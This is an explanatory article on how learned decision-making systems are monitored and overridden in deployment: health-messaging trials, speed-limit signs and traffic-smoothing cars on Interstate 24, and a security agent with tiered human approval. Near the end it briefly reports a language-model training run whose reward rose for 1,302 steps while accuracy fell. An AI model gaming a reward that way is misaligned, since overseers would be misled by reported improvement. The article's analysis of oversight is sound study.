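The fallbacks did not prevent one failure. Early in the trial, staff noticed on their dashboard that very few participants had any messages scheduled. The central program had not waited long enough for the server's answer and had sent blank schedules to some phones. The fallback of following the last schedule received did not help, because that schedule was blank. The engineers fixed the program on the next business day.

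In their paper on monitoring, Trella and colleagues divide problems into red (harm to participants or to the data), yellow (harm to the agent's ability to learn or choose) and green (issues to document for later analysis). They class the blank schedules as green because the fault lay outside the agent, and report that the agent had caused no red problems by spring 2024. A count of red problems alone would therefore leave out the people who got no messages.

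### Whether the agent learned anything useful

Over the trial, the agent became more confident that messages helped in some states. This could have been luck, because random actions sometimes precede good brushing. To check, Trella and colleagues built a simulator from the data of 72 participants, leaving out seven whose records an engineering error had spoiled. For each of 16 states, they simulated the trial 500 times with messages having no effect in that state, then compared the agent's confidence in those runs with its confidence in the real trial.

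They highlight three of the states:

| Time | Recent brushing | Recent messages | Opened the app the day before | What the agent appeared to learn | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | Poor, about 28 seconds | 20% of occasions | No | Messages help | Probably real |
| Morning | Nearly ideal, about 100 seconds | 45% of occasions | Yes | Messages don't help | Probably real |
| Morning | Poor, about 28 seconds | 45% of occasions | No | Messages help | Probably luck |

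The check was worth doing because a graph of the agent's growing confidence in the third state looked like successful learning. The two positive results also need some caution. If the agent had learned nothing and each of 16 states had a 5% chance of passing by luck, we would still expect about one to pass.

The check also does not show how much the learning improved participants' brushing, because every participant had the learning agent and no group received messages on a fixed or purely random schedule. In the same simulator, good brushing averaged 69.7 seconds when all participants shared one policy and 69.4 seconds when each had a separate one. That difference is statistically clear over 500 simulated trials but too small to matter much for dental health.

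### When the fallback crashes with the agent

MiWaves ran from March to May 2024 with 122 participants, each for 30 days. Its agent decided twice a day whether to send a message, and it updated its policy daily. If the agent returned no decision, a separate program, the backend controller, was supposed to choose at random with a 50% chance of sending a message. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that three problems with the agent triggered a fallback.

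*Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent and its backend controller, running on the same computer, competed for memory until both crashed. The coin flip could not replace the agent because the controller that flipped the coin had crashed too. A safety filter that relies on the same broken thermometer as the agent has the same weakness. The engineers added memory and an automatic warning, which went off once more before the trial ended. Ghosh and colleagues recommend reserving resources for each program.

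Oralytics was better protected when its server failed, because its schedules were already on the participants' phones. A fallback controller on a machine needs the same independence. If it runs on the agent's processor or waits for a message from the agent's server, it may stop working just when it has to take over.

Another fault gave people the wrong actions without causing a crash. On the first day of MiWaves, staff removed several fraudulent participants, but the agent's list of participants was not updated to match the real one. As a result, one person received the action meant for another. Checking the probabilities could not have revealed the mix-up because they were all within their limits. The engineers corrected the fault within a day and added a check that the two lists matched.

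In both trials, the checks for too many or too few messages and for probabilities outside the allowed range never found a problem. This is reassuring about the agent's choices, but it means neither trial tested how well staff would respond to one. The memory warning was added only after crashes of the kind it was designed to prevent. Trella and colleagues point out that some problems are visible only after the harm is done, since a week's messages can't be counted until the week is over.

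The Oralytics engineers had little time before the trial and wrote broad checks, such as a single alarm for any failed communication with the backend controller. They then spent more time during the trial finding out what each alarm meant. The MiWaves team wrote narrower checks in advance and found causes faster.

Keeping good records is as important as having good alarms. In the earlier HeartSteps project, an agent decided five times a day whether to suggest physical activity, using estimated step counts when the real ones arrived late. The database later replaced the estimates with the real counts, so nobody could reconstruct the data the agent had used for those decisions. For Oralytics and MiWaves, the researchers logged the inputs, random seeds and policy versions, then recomputed the policy's parameters after each update and compared them with the log. They could do this even after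 fixing a bug in MiWaves that gave the agent the wrong time of day, because they had recorded which version made each decision.

### Speed-limit signs near Nashville

A traffic system in Tennessee makes far more decisions than the health apps, but its policy was frozen before it went live. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, trained it with a version of PPO for several cooperating agents. Since 8 March 2024 it has set the speed limits on 67 electronic signs along 17 miles of Interstate 24, to slow drivers gradually before they reach a traffic jam. Every 30 seconds, each sign's agent chooses 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph.

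The researchers trained eight agents on a simulated seven-mile stretch where only 5% of drivers obeyed the signs. They then tested the policy on a longer simulated road, ran it on live sensor data without changing any signs, and finally let it control the real signs. They mention sampling from the permitted limits but don't say how random the deployed policy is or how it performs without that randomness.

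The first of four overrides is a mask. It prevents a sign from showing more than 10 mph above the next one down the road, so that drivers never have to slow by more than 10 mph between signs. If the next sign shows 40, this one can show at most 50. Three corrections follow:

- **Matching the traffic.** When the agent chooses 30, or chooses 70 on a crowded road, a formula brings the limit close to the measured speed. If traffic moves at 43 mph and the next sign shows 50, a choice of 30 becomes 50.
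- **Legal maximum.** Ten of the signs stand where the maximum is below 70 mph, so a higher choice becomes that maximum.
- **No isolated peaks.** If three signs in a row would show 30, 60 and 50, the middle one changes to 30.

Some overrides serve purposes other than preventing accidents, and these can also remove some of the benefit of learning. The transport authority wanted speed limits close to the actual speed of traffic so that it could explain them to drivers. Zhang and colleagues accept that this requirement rules out more unusual ways of breaking up traffic waves.

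The order of the corrections also matters. Suppose a sign with a legal maximum of 55 mph is about to show 60, and the mask allows the sign before it to show 70. The legal correction then lowers the 60 to 55, so drivers see a drop of 15 mph instead of 10. A system with several overrides therefore needs a check on the final action, which the traffic centre's software performs before it posts the limits.

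Zhang and colleagues analysed 8.9 million decisions from the first seven weeks. These are the shares that the three corrections changed:

| Direction and time | All 67 signs | The 57 signs with a maximum of 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound, all day | 18.7% | 1.6% |
| Westbound, morning peak | 21.7% | 6.9% |
| Eastbound, all day | 12.7% | 2.5% |
| Eastbound, afternoon peak | 15.7% | 13.4% |

The paper's summary says that the policy is in control up to 98% of the time, a figure taken from the top right cell, where the corrections changed only 1.6% of decisions. Leaving out the ten signs with lower limits is reasonable for judging how well the policy handles traffic, because on an empty road it keeps choosing 70 and the correction is trivial. But an all-day average also includes the hours when traffic flows freely and 70 is the right limit. In the peak hours, when drivers most need warning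 of a jam, the corrections acted four to five times as often.

The table leaves out the mask, whose effects Zhang and colleagues count as the policy's own choices. It therefore doesn't show how often the policy would break the 10 mph rule without the mask. A team could measure this with little extra work by logging the policy's preferred action both before and after the mask is applied.

Zhang and colleagues also found that sensor readings from the real road differed more from those in the simulator than real days differed from each other. They consider the policy robust because its speed limits seldom needed correction despite this mismatch. However, a limit is corrected only if it breaks the rules, so a sign that always showed a permitted but useless limit would need no correction either. Their 2024 paper does not report crashes, speeds or travel times with and without the policy. It cites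 a Belgian study in which injury crashes fell by 18% after variable speed limits were introduced, but that study did not evaluate this policy.

### One hundred cars on the same road

In November 2022, researchers put learned speed controllers into 100 cars on the same interstate. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) call it the largest test up to 2023 of automated vehicles designed to smooth traffic. When one driver brakes too hard, the next may brake harder, until cars further back come to a stop. A car that leaves a little more room and changes speed gently can weaken this wave of braking.

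The policies learned in a simulator, where one car repeated a journey recorded on Interstate 24, an automated car followed it, and 24 simulated human drivers followed the automated car. On the road, the system controlled speed but not steering. The cars did not communicate with each other, but a central server sent them data about traffic further ahead. These data were about three minutes old and averaged over all lanes on stretches of 500 to 800 metres.

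At 100 km/h, a car covers five kilometres in three minutes. The server's data could help the car prepare for a distant jam but could not warn it that the vehicle in front was braking, so collision protection had to come from an onboard system that reacted much faster.

The team developed one kind of controller that set the car's acceleration and another that set a target speed for its adaptive cruise control, the standard system that slows a car when it gets too close to the one ahead. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that setting a target speed is safe and smooth by design and easy to use on many cars. If the policy sets a target of 110 km/h behind a car travelling at 60 km/h, the cruise control keeps its distance and stays near 60 km/h.

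This protection is limited by what the cruise control can do. Ordinary cruise control monitors only the road ahead, so it would also slow to a requested 40 km/h with faster traffic behind. The target speed therefore needs a lower limit. Jang and colleagues also note that adaptive cruise control can produce stop-and-go waves, so the system that prevents collisions may undo some of the smoothing that the policy was trained to provide.

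### Staged permissions for software agents

An agent that works on a computer network can delete data or lock people out of their accounts within seconds. Engineers can test its actions on a copy of the network, restrict which systems it can reach, limit how fast it acts, and require a person to approve the most serious steps. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) applies most of these measures to an agent that investigates possible intruders.

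A PPO policy chooses the next step of an investigation, such as looking up a suspicious account or examining the firewall. A mask stops it from giving a verdict until it has evidence from at least two sources. A language model then writes an explanation for the human analyst, and a second one checks whether the evidence supports the recommendation. What happens next depends on how much harm the action could do:

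| Type of action | Example | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reading information | Searching logs | Automatic, with a record |
| Reversible change | Quarantining an inbox | Automatic after the second language model approves |
| Serious or irreversible change | Disconnecting a part of the network | A person must approve |

The system tests each change on a simplified copy of the network before making it, to see, for example, whether it would cut off the only DNS server. It also writes a script to undo the change. If the agent misbehaves, an administrator can switch the whole system back to simple rule-based logging in under a minute.

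The levels exist because people cannot approve every action. Vallabhaneni and colleagues say a typical security centre receives 10,000 to 100,000 alerts a day. At one minute each, 10,000 approvals would take 167 hours a day. People would soon approve requests without reading them, so it makes sense to ask them only about actions that nobody can undo.

The boundary between reversible and irreversible actions is less clear than the table makes it look. An administrator can unlock an account in a second, but its owner may already have missed a deadline. The harm also depends on how fast the agent acts. If a faulty agent locks one account per second, and people need ten minutes to notice and one more to switch it off, it will lock 660 accounts. With a limit of five per hour, it would lock only five. Vallabhaneni and colleagues mention rate limits but give no figures for them.

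Their description also contradicts itself on the most important point. It requires a person to approve every change to the infrastructure in one passage, but lets the system make reversible changes automatically in another. An operator would have to settle this before using the design.

The evidence for SENTINEL-RL comes from recorded data rather than live use. The researchers used 58 days of anonymised activity from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which includes staged attacks, and kept the last eight days for testing. The agent found 87% of all attacks, and 91% of the cases it flagged were real attacks. The other 9% were false alarms, and the system's automatic level could quarantine the inboxes of the people involved. The median time from the first warning sign to an explained recommendation was 6.3 seconds.

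Vallabhaneni and colleagues state that the agent earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, but they report an average total reward of 8.74 per investigation, close to a stated maximum of 9, and don't explain the discrepancy. They also don't report how often the mask, the second language model or the test copy stopped an action. Their design is a useful list of precautions, but the results don't show which ones are needed.

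### What operators' own reports cannot show

In most of these cases, the people who report on the system also built it. They know it best, but they also choose what to count and whether to publish. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book on training language models, argues that the published record contains only the small share of training runs that worked. Verma also describes results that misled the experimenter, including a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. An operator who watched only the reward would have reported steady improvement. Companies probably underreport failures of overrides too, because they have little to gain from describing an accident that their safeguards did not prevent.

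A live record with millions of decisions can also look stronger than it is. The 8.9 million decisions on Interstate 24 come from 48 days. A broken data feed could affect every sign at once for hours, so the effective sample size for that kind of fault is closer to 48 than to 8.9 million. If the days were independent and none had such a fault, they would show with 95% confidence only that it happens on fewer than about 6% of days.

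The largest gap in these records is that they lack a comparison. If a correction lowers a speed limit and no crash follows, there might have been no crash without the correction either. Before-and-after comparisons are also weak, because traffic, weather and people's habits change. The traffic authority could get much better evidence by choosing at random each day whether to run the learned policy or a simple rule-based one, with the same safety corrections applied to both.

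*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a planned trial that will include a random comparison of this kind. The plan is to enrol 150 heart patients for about 36 weeks and assign roughly half of them to a learning agent that suggests physical activity. Before the agent starts learning, a coin flip will determine whether each suggestion is sent, so the agent will start with data on both choices. Comparing the two halves can show whether the programme as a whole helps. To isolate the benefit of learning, the other half would need to receive the same suggestions at random or on a fixed schedule.
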